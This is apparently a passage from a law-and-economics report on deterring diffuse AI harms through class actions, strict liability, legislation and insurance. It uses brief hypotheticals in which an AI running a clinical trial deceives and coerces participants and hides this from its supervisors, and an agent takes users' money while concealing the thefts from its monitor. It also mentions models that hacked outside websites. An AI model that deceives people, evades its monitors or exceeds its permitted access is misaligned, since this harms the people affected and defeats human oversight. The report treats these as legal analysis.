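Fitzpatrick relies on five studies of real companies. The oldest, from 1981, is about price-fixing in white bread. Of the five, it covers the harm most like diffuse harm, because price-fixing costs each shopper very little per loaf. Michael Block, Frederick Nold and Gregory Sidak measured how far the price of bread exceeded the cost of its ingredients in different parts of the United States from 1965 to 1976. They compared this markup with the budget of the Justice Department's antitrust division.

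A study of bakers found that bigger government budgets for enforcing the law against price-fixing did not reduce markups until 1972. It attributed the change to bakers' growing fear of private class actions, which became possible in their modern form in 1966 and let customers recover three times their loss. Settlements in these suits were almost ten times as large as government fines.

The timing leaves room for doubt, because the United States also had price controls from 1971 to 1974 and wheat prices rose sharply in 1973. Either could have reduced bakers' markups.

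The other four studies are about securities class actions, in which shareholders sue over false or missing information. Two of them use a natural experiment from 2010, when the Supreme Court shielded some foreign companies from American securities class actions. Both found that those companies then told their shareholders less. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the companies had done nothing themselves to remove the threat.

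A third study, covering 1996 to 2010, found that companies at higher risk of a suit disclosed more, updated their disclosures more often and made them easier to read. The gap narrowed after 2005, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring the same disclosures from everyone. The fourth, covering 1997 to 2008, found that companies manipulated their earnings less after another company in their industry or region faced a suit for doing so.

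Fitzpatrick found one contrary study, in which Canadian companies disclosed more than American ones even though American securities law is tougher. He reasonably gives it less weight because the two countries differ in many other ways.

The reported securities results give the direction of the effect but not its size, so they can't show whether a threat of this kind would be enough to justify a $30 million precaution. Telling shareholders more is usually cheap, like adding a consent screen. Large investors also watch a company far more closely than a user who lost $4 would.

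Fitzpatrick's paper and Simard's survey both involved parties with a stake in the subject. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, supported the publication of Fitzpatrick's paper. Simard acknowledges that the companies she surveyed had a reason to play down the value of class actions.

### Whether paying victims adds to deterrence

Gilles and Friedman argued that it doesn't matter for deterrence who receives a settlement, as long as the company pays. Gold (2016) disagrees in *Compensation's Role in Deterrence*, which contrasts two settlements of similar size. Pepsi paid $9 million over the labels on its Naked Juice drinks, with $5.5 million set aside for customers. Facebook paid $9.5 million over a privacy complaint, and all of it went to charity and the lawyers.

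Companies that settle normally deny wrongdoing, so the public has to guess whether they did anything wrong. Gold argues that if class actions usually pay victims, people will see a settlement as a sign that the company hurt somebody. If the money usually goes elsewhere, people will see class actions as a way for lawyers to extort money, so a settlement will damage a company's reputation less and companies will have less to fear from being sued.

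Suppose the assistant's developer expects to pay $20 million in damages for a flaw that would cost $30 million to fix. The damages alone are not enough to make it fix the flaw, but it will if it also expects the suit to cost it $15 million in lost business.

Gold was responding partly to Fitzpatrick's earlier proposal to give lawyers the entire recovery in small-claims cases. The proposal would attract more lawyers and so produce more suits, but each suit might do less damage to the defendant's reputation. Gold doesn't claim to know which effect is larger.

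Gold's argument is plausible, and Fitzpatrick himself cites a few studies in which damage to a company's reputation deterred more than the payment did. But Gold's evidence that compensation matters comes from speeches in Congress, remarks by judges and opinion polls. It shows that people want victims to be paid, but it doesn't show that paying them makes companies behave better. The effect also depends on what class actions usually do, so an individual lawyer or judge has little reason to protect it.

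### Products withheld from Illinois

BIPA allows a more direct comparison, because people in Illinois can sue over a face scan and people in most other states can't. Several companies have kept products or features out of Illinois. Sony does not sell its robot dog Aibo there, because the dog recognises faces. In January 2018 Google's Arts & Culture app began matching selfies to museum portraits, but not for users in Illinois or Texas. Amazon's Ring added face recognition to its doorbells in December 2025, but left out Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon.

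This is good evidence of deterrence because the company, the product and the date are the same in every state, and no court had ordered the companies to stay away. But only the Texas attorney general can enforce that state's biometric law, so Google and Amazon may have feared government penalties as much as private suits. Sony's decision is easier to attribute to private suits because Sony singled out Illinois.

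Withholding a product from a whole state is a drastic response to a law that only requires written consent. One reason may be that a robot dog or a doorbell also scans visitors, who have not consented. People in Illinois who would have consented lose the product too, so some of this deterrence may do more harm than good.

The history of BIPA also suggests that suits affect what companies do more than the statute alone does. White Castle allegedly did not start asking for its employees' consent until ten years after the law took effect, when suits had started to appear.

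Facebook made the largest change. In November 2021, nine months after a judge approved its $650 million BIPA settlement, it announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. The settlement probably contributed, but it is impossible to say how much. Facebook made the change worldwide, not just in Illinois. The Federal Trade Commission had also ordered it in 2019 to get clear consent for new uses of face recognition, and the technology had become very unpopular.

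These are all large companies whose decisions made the news. A better test would compare how many ordinary employers in Illinois and in a neighbouring state such as Indiana asked for written consent before and after the Rosenbach ruling in January 2019. Quietly adding a consent form may be the most common response to BIPA, and it is also the hardest to see.

### How AI developers have responded to copyright suits

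Before selling shares to the public in the United States, companies must file an S-1, which lists the risks to investors. Anthropic published its S-1 in October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks. According to ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*, the company wrote that courts have not definitively settled how some copyright doctrines apply to AI training, and defended its own practices as fair use.

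Such warnings show that a developer has thought about lawsuits, but not that it has changed anything. The SEC requires them, and shareholders may sue a company that leaves out a risk.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. One would expect this from a document written for investors. A harm is a risk to shareholders if the company will have to pay for it, but it costs them nothing if there is no chance of enforcement.

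Anthropic's treatment of books is better evidence. According to Judge Alsup's June 2025 ruling in Bartz, the company became less keen on training on pirated books for legal reasons. In February 2024 it hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to find another source, and it later bought and scanned millions of printed books. Nobody had sued Anthropic over books until the Bartz authors did that August, but other authors had already sued OpenAI and Meta, so this looks like general deterrence.

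The threat of a suit changed how Anthropic acquired new books, but the company kept the pirated copies it already had, which later led to the Bartz settlement.

Other developers have paid for licences. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* reports that OpenAI and others signed multimillion-dollar deals with major publishers, partly to avoid litigation. Anthropic had not disclosed any at the time. OpenAI signed agreements with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer before The New York Times sued it in December 2023. But a licence can also give a developer archives and fresh news that are hard to get otherwise, so OpenAI might have signed some of these deals without any threat of a suit.

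### Changes to chatbots after injury suits

Developers have also changed their chatbots after suits over deaths and injuries. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, and the company introduced parental controls for ChatGPT the following month. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, faced a similar suit in October 2024 over the death of a 14-year-old. It added protections for teenagers, and in November 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

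These companies also faced pressures other than the suits. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and in October California passed SB 243. The deaths were also in the news. The suits probably sped up the changes, partly by making details of the conversations public, but this is hard to confirm because there is no group of similar companies that faced only the other pressures.

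The pressure from suits has since grown. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, that Character.AI had settled, and that more than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI.

These cases show that AI developers respond to some kinds of liability. They are much weaker evidence that developers respond to liability for diffuse harm, because a family that has lost a child has a claim large enough to attract a lawyer without a class action.

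### Payouts compared with revenue

Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is the largest payment in this field, but the company has grown so fast that the sum now looks small next to its revenue and cash. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion and its cash on hand as $131 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) reports revenue of $16.286 billion for the entire first half of the year. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1.5 billion in about eight days.

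The company was much smaller when it agreed to pay. In August 2025 its revenue was running at a little over $5 billion a year, so the settlement came to more than three months of revenue, which would be enough to concern any board.

Apple's $250 million settlement over Siri's delayed AI features, by contrast, was about 0.06 percent of its 2025 revenue, or roughly five hours of sales.

A payment can deter even if it is small compared with revenue, though, as long as it exceeds the cost of prevention. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, the $200 million harm in the running example equals about 26 hours of revenue, and the $30 million needed to prevent it equals about four hours. A developer that compares the two will still fix the flaw if *q* is above 15 percent. But both sums may be too small for senior managers to make the comparison.

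A developer's revenue matters more when preventing the harm takes time. Suppose that getting training data lawfully would delay a developer's next model by three months and cost it a tenth of its revenue over that period. If its revenue were $16.8 billion a quarter, the delay would cost $1.68 billion. Even if the developer were sure to pay $1.5 billion for using the data unlawfully, that would be too little to make it wait.

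## Strict liability for AI developers

Strict liability is one way to make developers take a possible lawsuit more seriously. It makes the lawsuit easier for the assistant's users to win, because they would no longer have to prove that the developer was careless.

### Easier cases and less risky activity

A negligence case over an AI model is largely an argument about what the developer should have done, so experts have to work out how the company tested the model, what it knew and what a safer design would have cost. Strict liability makes most of that work unnecessary. Suppose it raises the class's chance of winning from 25 to 50 percent and cuts the lawyer's costs from $5 million to $3 million. The developer's expected liability doubles to $100 million, so it will pay for any prevention that costs less.

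The lawyer also needs fewer clients to break even, 6 million instead of 20 million, because each class member is now worth 50 cents in expected fees rather than 25. If class waivers bind 80 percent of the users, the remaining 10 million are enough for a lawsuit. But the developer still won't fix the flaw, because half of those users' $40 million is $20 million, less than the $30 million cost of prevention.

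Strict liability changes very little for a user suing alone. The user's expected recovery rises from $1 to $2, and even if the cost of a suit fell from $10,000 to $1,000, it would still be 500 times the expected recovery.

Shavell's best-known argument for strict liability concerns how much of a risky activity a company undertakes. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it ignores them when it decides how much to do. Let *z* be the amount of activity, such as the number of tasks a developer's AI agents carry out, and let *b(z)* be the benefit. If *x* is the cost of care per task and *p(x)h* the expected harm per task, society wants the largest possible value of

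*b(z) − z(x + p(x)h)*.

A strictly liable company that pays for all the harm it causes takes this whole expression into account. Under negligence, a careful company isn't liable for the harm it still causes, so it considers only *b(z) − zx* and engages in too much of the activity.

Suppose AI agents run errands online, and even with reasonable care one errand in 50 costs a stranger $4. A million errands then do $80,000 of harm. If the developer earns $50,000 from them after its other costs, and nobody else gains, the errands do more harm than good. A developer liable only for negligence will run them anyway. Under strict liability it would lose $30,000, so it would stop or find a safer method. But strict liability deters the developer only if it pays, and strangers who lose $4 have the same trouble suing as anyone else with a small loss.

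### Losses of money alone

Strict liability doesn't help people whose losses tort law doesn't cover. American courts rarely award tort damages for purely economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from an injury to the plaintiff's body or property. This economic loss rule applies whether liability is strict or based on negligence.

In East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval (1986), companies that had chartered oil tankers sued the maker of turbines that had malfunctioned and damaged only themselves. The Supreme Court held that the maker was not liable in tort under either negligence or strict liability. Buyers whose purchase works badly have to rely on their contract, which for an AI product is the terms of use that the developer wrote.

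The rule also affects people who have no contract with the company. A 2015 leak from a gas storage site near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. In 2019, California's Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence, because it saw no workable way to decide which of the many people with knock-on losses should be paid.

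Economists add that some of these losses are not losses to society, because the customers spend their money elsewhere. For example, the AI agent in Australia allegedly bumped somebody from a fitness class, but another person gained the place.

Neither reason fits the assistant very well, because its users are a known group and their losses do not spread to anyone else. A court would probably still treat each $4 loss as a matter for the contract. If the flaw had instead burned out a $4 valve in each user's heating system, that would be property damage, and strict product liability could cover the same $200 million.

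Exceptions include fraud and many consumer-protection statutes, some of which don't require proof of carelessness. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, can make a company return money it obtained through a misleading practice even if the company meant no harm. Private plaintiffs can get only their money back, so the law helps if the developer overcharged them $4 but not if they lost the $4 to somebody else. A new strict liability statute might therefore add little to what overcharged customers can already claim.

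### Damages for near misses

Weil makes the most developed case for strict liability, and he is mainly concerned with catastrophes. He argues that negligence requires developers only to follow established safety practices, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems safe. Under strict liability, a developer has to pay for all the harm it causes, so it has a reason to look for better methods. He also thinks strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they don't have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field.

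No developer could pay for a large enough catastrophe, so Weil would add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial tricks and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from the humans and the weaker AI system supervising it. The drug injures 100 people, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which would be divided among the 100 victims, giving each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

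Existing law makes such an award hard to obtain. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil acknowledges that they are reluctant to approve a high multiple of the victim's loss. The Supreme Court suggested in State Farm v. Campbell (2003) that few awards above nine times the loss would be constitutional, and this one is 200 times the loss. The award also depends heavily on the estimate of the risk, since a jury that chose 0.4 percent instead of 0.2 would add $2 billion. Weil replies that a regulator also has to estimate such risks, and has to do so before a failure has provided any evidence.

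Near-miss damages could occasionally make a tiny loss worth suing over. Suppose an agent took $4 from each of 50 million accounts and hid the thefts from the software monitoring it. If a jury put the expected cost of the wider danger this revealed at $2 billion, each user could claim another $40. An ordinary billing error reveals no such danger, so users could not claim these extra damages for one.

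Weil chose liability over a tax on AI partly because he expects AI's harms to be "more concentrated and traceable" than those of carbon emissions. That expectation is reasonable for a botched clinical trial but not for small losses spread across a whole population. He would rather have legislatures adopt his rules, along with an insurance requirement, than wait for courts to develop them, because developers need to know the rules in advance.

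### Two model bills for the states

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published two model bills. Neither has any force unless a state adopts it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make developers of the largest models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Victims could sue individually or as a class. Companies that only use or resell a model would not be liable.

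The bill adds up some kinds of harm over 12 months, so 500 separate injuries could count even if no single event hurt more than one person. This unusual rule would suit some widespread harms. But the assistant's $200 million in losses falls far short of the threshold, and lost money may not count as property damage. A threshold also creates a sharp jump in incentives. A developer that expected to cause $900 million of property damage would owe nothing under this bill, but at $1.1 billion it could owe the full amount.

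The other proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, has no minimum. It would declare the most capable models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers, so that existing state product liability law would apply to them. Some courts have already moved in this direction. In Garcia v. Character.AI, a suit over the death of a 14-year-old, the court allowed a product liability claim against the developer to proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

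Plaintiffs would still have to prove a defect. A court would decide whether a model was defective by considering how well the developer tested it, whether people could realistically intervene to stop it, and what protection it had against misuse. The bill does not define "harm", so the economic loss rule would presumably still exclude the $4 losses.

Both state bills would void terms of use that send these claims to arbitration. A state probably can't do this, because the Supreme Court held in Concepcion that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state rules of this kind. A federal bill could, because Congress can amend the Act.

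### Bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let people bring product liability claims against AI developers in federal court. Their summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and unreasonably dangerous or defective products as grounds for liability. Individuals, classes, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue.

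The bill combines negligence with strict liability. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025), from the magazine Reason, quotes a provision that makes developers liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care". But *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, from the law firm Leake & Andersson, explains that a developer would be liable for unreasonably dangerous or defective products even if it had taken "all possible care". A court could also infer a design defect from the kind of accident that happened, without proof of the specific flaw.

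The act's section on contracts may be its most useful part for diffuse harm. Developers could not enforce terms that waive users' rights, dictate where or how they sue, or unreasonably limit liability. This would probably end class waivers for claims under the act, which would let all 50 million users sue together. They could recover $4 each only if the act treats a purely financial loss as harm. The sponsors' summary refers to harm to a "business or consumer" but does not define "harm".

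The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first. Durbin is leaving the Senate at the same time.

Hawley returned to the subject in September 2026, after developers disclosed that their models had hacked outside companies and government websites. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he planned a bill to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. He and Democratic senator Chris Murphy have since introduced legislation on civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

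Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, because it normally means ignoring a serious risk. Requiring proof of it would therefore make it harder to hold developers liable, which is the opposite of what strict liability does. The law professor Paul Ohm urged senators at the September hearing to adopt strict liability for developers. He also thought that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already be used against developers.

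In October, the Democratic representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That could help people like the one who lost a place in the fitness class, but each has so little at stake that they would still need to sue together.

### Federal efforts to override state law

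States write most American tort law, so AI developers' liability depends heavily on whether Congress overrides it, which lawyers call preemption. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House published a framework for legislation, which is not binding and warns against "open-ended liability" (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state AI laws.

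Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. In May, after xAI and the Justice Department sued, Colorado did replace its 2024 AI law with a weaker one based on notices, but no court had ruled on the suits.

Several drafts in Congress would go further. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. That bill might also impose a duty of care. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants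 to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would let an official supervise developers, rather than give victims a right to claim damages.

A draft called the Trump America AI Act combines a duty to prevent foreseeable harm with limited preemption of state law. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, notes that states could still give people more protection than the draft does.

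The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, is narrower. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve laws that apply to everyone, such as ordinary tort law. BIPA and California's wiretapping law should also survive, since neither is specific to AI. A new state law that made developers pay damages would probably survive too. The Future of Life Institute's product bill is less likely to survive, because it would also require developers to keep test results and incident reports for six years.

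In November, Trahan proposed preserving any state law more protective than the bill. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so preemption that removes people's right to sue looks less likely than it did a year earlier.

### The European directive

The European Union has gone further than the United States and written strict product liability for AI into law. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, but not free open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. Even a careful developer is liable for a defective product, but it can usually avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time.

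Claimants still have to prove the defect, their loss and that the defect caused the loss. If proving the defect or the causal link is excessively difficult for technical reasons, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown it is likely. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence. These rules should considerably reduce the cost of a case against an AI developer.

The directive covers death and physical injury, medically recognised harm to mental health, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes the defective product itself, property used only for work, and data used for work, even if also used privately. The 1985 directive it replaces required more than €500 of property damage. The new one has no minimum, which matters for diffuse harm because the old threshold ruled out small property claims no matter how many people had them.

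If a flaw in the assistant corrupted personal files and each user had to spend €4 to recover them, European users would now have a claim. But the directive's preamble says that pure economic loss, such as a €4 overcharge, does not by itself trigger liability, and neither do privacy breaches or discrimination. The directive therefore does not cover overcharging, voiceprints or biased refund filters, which are three of the small harms most likely to come from AI. People have to use consumer, data-protection or equality law for those.

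European consumer organisations can bring product liability claims on behalf of groups of consumers under the EU's 2020 directive on collective actions. The directive covers the old product liability rules, and references to those rules now count as references to the new ones. Each country decides whether people must sign up to be included in a claim. Germany requires it, so few people would join a case to recover €4. The Netherlands includes its own residents unless they opt out, which makes a claim for millions of people much more realistic.

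### Courts, juries and innovation

American courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability for AI without new legislation. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that they probably won't do so if they see AI as socially useful. This fits the traditional rule for dangerous activities, under which courts consider how common an activity is and how much it is worth to the community. Unlike explosives, chatbots are common and don't frighten people. Calo thinks negligence law can still improve testing and safeguards, as it has in computer security.

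Abraham and Sharkey, specialists in tort law, doubt that any single rule will work. In *Untangling AI Liability*, they propose negligence for some kinds of AI harm and product liability, strict liability or special legislation for others. This seems right for diffuse harm, because the best rule for a damaged heating valve may be useless for a stolen voiceprint.

A common criticism of liability is that it leaves technical decisions to judges and juries. They decide years after the event, often with no background in the subject, and two juries may disagree about the same design. A developer that can't predict the result may withhold a useful product. Under strict liability, courts don't have to decide what reasonable care would have been, which is the hardest of those decisions. They may still have to decide what caused the loss and, where the law requires a defect, whether the product was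 defective.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) proposes letting AI developers choose to be supervised by private bodies that the government authorises. Developers that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort suits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball expects AI to change too quickly for traditional regulation, and also sees shortcomings in tort liability during the transition to advanced AI.

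The assistant's users would give up very little in his exchange. The protection would not cover a flaw that loses them $4, because that is not misuse by a customer. It also would not extend to consumer-protection or civil rights law, on which many claims over small harms depend.

Strict liability's effect on innovation is a more serious difficulty. In the earlier example, a million errands earned the developer $50,000 and did $80,000 of harm. Suppose they are also worth $100,000 to other people, beyond what the developer can charge. The errands then do $70,000 more good than harm, but a strictly liable developer would still stop running them. Weil proposes subsidising the benefits directly instead of letting developers impose harm on others. A subsidy of a little over $30,000 would keep the errands going, but someone would have to calculate the amount.

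### Reasons not to look for flaws

Ketan Ramakrishnan prefers to build on negligence rather than strict liability. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that negligence takes better account of the benefits an activity brings to other people. He also warns that liability discourages developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. Because society relies heavily on developers to find those risks, he considers liability alone inadequate and in some respects perverse.

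This could happen with the assistant. Suppose outsiders are unlikely to notice the flaw if the developer never tests for it, so *q* is only 5 percent and the expected bill is $10 million. If the developer does test, its lawyers know that the results could come out in a lawsuit, which would raise *q* to 50 percent and the expected bill to $100 million. It would then spend $30 million on the fix instead. Not testing is $20 million cheaper, so the developer doesn't test, and its users lose $200 million.

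Strict liability only partly reduces this problem. The developer's liability would no longer depend on what it knew, but users would still need evidence that the flaw existed and caused their losses. If *q* were 50 percent whether or not the developer tested, testing would save it $70 million, minus the cost of the test. It therefore helps if users can prove their case without the developer's records.

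Under the Future of Life Institute's product bill, a court would consider whether the developer had tested its model properly, and could draw an unfavourable conclusion if records were missing. Developers would then have less reason to avoid learning about risks, though they could still choose tests that were unlikely to find expensive problems. Ramakrishnan wants regulation that lets government or neutral experts check how developers investigate risks.

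He also proposes two changes to negligence law that would make some cases easier. One is a malfunction doctrine, similar to an existing rule in product liability. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly fell short of the safety that people were entitled to expect, the case could go to a jury without further proof of carelessness. Anat Lior, another law professor, similarly told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software.

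The other change would extend developers' duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong, which would create an exception to the economic loss rule. If the assistant had secretly taken $4 from each user's bank account, the users could compare it to a thief and might overcome both obstacles, their lack of proof of carelessness and their purely financial loss. They probably could not if it had given them bad advice about which phone plan to buy.

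## Compulsory liability insurance

A developer that loses in court may not have enough money to pay. Compulsory liability insurance deals with this by requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of cover before they may operate. An insurer estimates the claims it will have to pay on a developer's behalf and sets the premium to match. The developer pays for its risks before it has harmed anyone, and if safer products bring lower premiums, it has a reason to make its product safer.

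### Developers that cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled how companies behave when they cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. They disregard any liability above what they own. If a company's assets *A* are smaller than the harm *h*, it chooses the level of care that minimises

*x + p(x)A*

instead of *x + p(x)h*, where *p(x)* is again the chance of an accident. It therefore takes too little care.

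Suppose the assistant's developer is a start-up with $100 million in assets, and a class action has a 25 percent chance of success. A developer that could pay the full $200 million would expect to lose $50 million, so it would spend $30 million to fix the flaw. The start-up can lose only its $100 million, so it expects to lose $25 million and leaves the flaw alone. If it had less than $80 million, it would not face a lawsuit, because a lawyer's expected fee would not cover the $5 million cost of the case.

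Compulsory cover of $200 million would change both results. The insurer would expect to pay $50 million if the flaw remained and nothing if the start-up removed it. A premium that reflected this difference would make the $30 million fix worthwhile. Lawyers would also know that there was money to collect.

Small AI companies can easily become judgment-proof, as Clearview AI did. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) points out that a start-up selling AI legal advice can serve thousands of people at low cost, so one systematic error could do far more damage than the start-up could pay for.

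A rich developer that causes many $4 losses can pay for them. Anthropic's $131 billion in cash is more than 600 times the harm in the running example. Companies of that size become judgment-proof only in a catastrophe, when the damage could run to trillions of dollars.

### What the premium measures

An insurer bases its premium on the claims it expects to pay, which may total much less than the harm its customer does. For the assistant's developer, the pure premium (the expected cost of claims, before the insurer adds its expenses and profit) is about $50 million if a class action is viable. If class waivers prevent one, the pure premium is close to zero, although the users still lose $200 million. An insurer that charged much more would lose the developer's business to a competitor.

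Compulsory insurance therefore passes *q* on to a rich developer without raising it. The insurance would give the developer a reason to spend $30 million only where the threat of a suit already gave it one.

Insurance may not cover some of the most common small harms. American courts often refuse to let a company insure against having to return money it wrongly took, because the company would in effect keep the money at its insurer's expense. If the assistant's users lost their $4 through an overcharge, the developer might have to pay the refunds itself.

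Even when claims are likely, the premium makes products safer only if the insurer can tell how careful the developer is. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't. Without insurance, a rich developer spends $30 million on the fix to avoid an expected bill of $50 million. With full cover from an insurer that can't detect the flaw, the developer pays the same premium whether or not it fixes the flaw. Compulsory insurance would then make things worse by removing the developer's financial reason to spend the $30 million.

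Insurers usually respond by leaving part of the loss with the customer. When *q* is 0.25, the developer will fix the flaw if it has to pay more than $120 million of any judgment itself. The start-up has only $100 million and can't pay that much, so its insurer has to inspect the product instead.

Some precautions are much easier to inspect than others. An insurer can see in a few minutes whether an app asks for consent before it makes a voiceprint. To find a flaw that costs each user $4, it might have to test the model on thousands of conversations and compare the results with customers' bills.

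Shavell also warns that a minimum requirement can shut out companies with few assets whose products would have been worth having. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, change one assumption in his model, so that care reduces the size of the harm rather than the chance of an accident. They find that banning judgment-proof parties could then be the best policy. Their assumption fits many AI flaws quite well, since a developer that notices an error in the first week harms far fewer people than one that takes a year. But a ban would also remove start-ups' useful products, and a legislature can't use the model to work out how much those are worth.

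### Weil's proposal to make insurers the inspectors

Several recent proposals would have the government license private auditors, called independent verification organizations, to check AI developers' safety. The developers would typically choose and pay their own auditors. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares these auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated. He would instead require developers to carry liability insurance and leave the checking to the insurer, which loses money if it underestimates the risk.

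Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, a testing company that began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who wanted honest tests of electrical equipment because they had to pay when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a product are usually the people it could hurt, so they demand safe ones. AI systems can also harm people who didn't buy them. The assistant harms its own customers, but they don't demand protection either, because few of them notice a $4 loss.

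Under Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum cover and make sure insurers could pay. It would not have to judge which models are safe. Insurers could hire the same experts an auditor would and make cover conditional on fixing problems.

Insurers have very little history of AI losses to work from, but Weil says they insured satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses. They could base premiums on a model's computing power, its safety test results and how widely the developer deploys it. They could also charge more where there is little evidence, so developers that are hard to evaluate would pay more. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company instead of one model. A major change, such as a new frontier training run, would trigger a new assessment.

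Weil limits all this to what he calls the "insurable layer", the harms that private capital can pay for. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a catastrophe on that scale would bankrupt the insurer as well as the developer. The insurer therefore has no more reason than a paid auditor to price such a risk accurately. For these risks, Weil would require insurers to publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He also suggests that developers share the cost of one another's catastrophes, that the government cover part of the largest losses, and that courts award punitive damages for near misses.

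A $200 million loss is well within what insurers can cover, but this helps the assistant's users only if somebody makes a claim. Weil expects insurers to encourage tighter security, better containment during tests and closer monitoring of AI agents, but none of these would necessarily catch a billing error. His argument is much stronger for a hacking incident, where a few victims have large losses and therefore a strong reason to sue.

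### The FRONTIER Act and SB 813

The FRONTIER Act is one of the auditing proposals that Weil wants to improve. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would require large developers to hire a licensed auditor and give it access to unredacted records at any time. This duty would apply to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day. The bill does not require insurance, though Weil thinks a single amendment could add it.

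The auditor would consider only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or causes $1 billion in property damage. It would have no duty to look for a flaw that costs people $4 each.

The bill went to two House committees on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Passage looks unlikely. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

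California's SB 813 was originally more generous to developers. If a private body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care, and an injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Weil objected that this kind of protection encourages developers to do only what certification requires.

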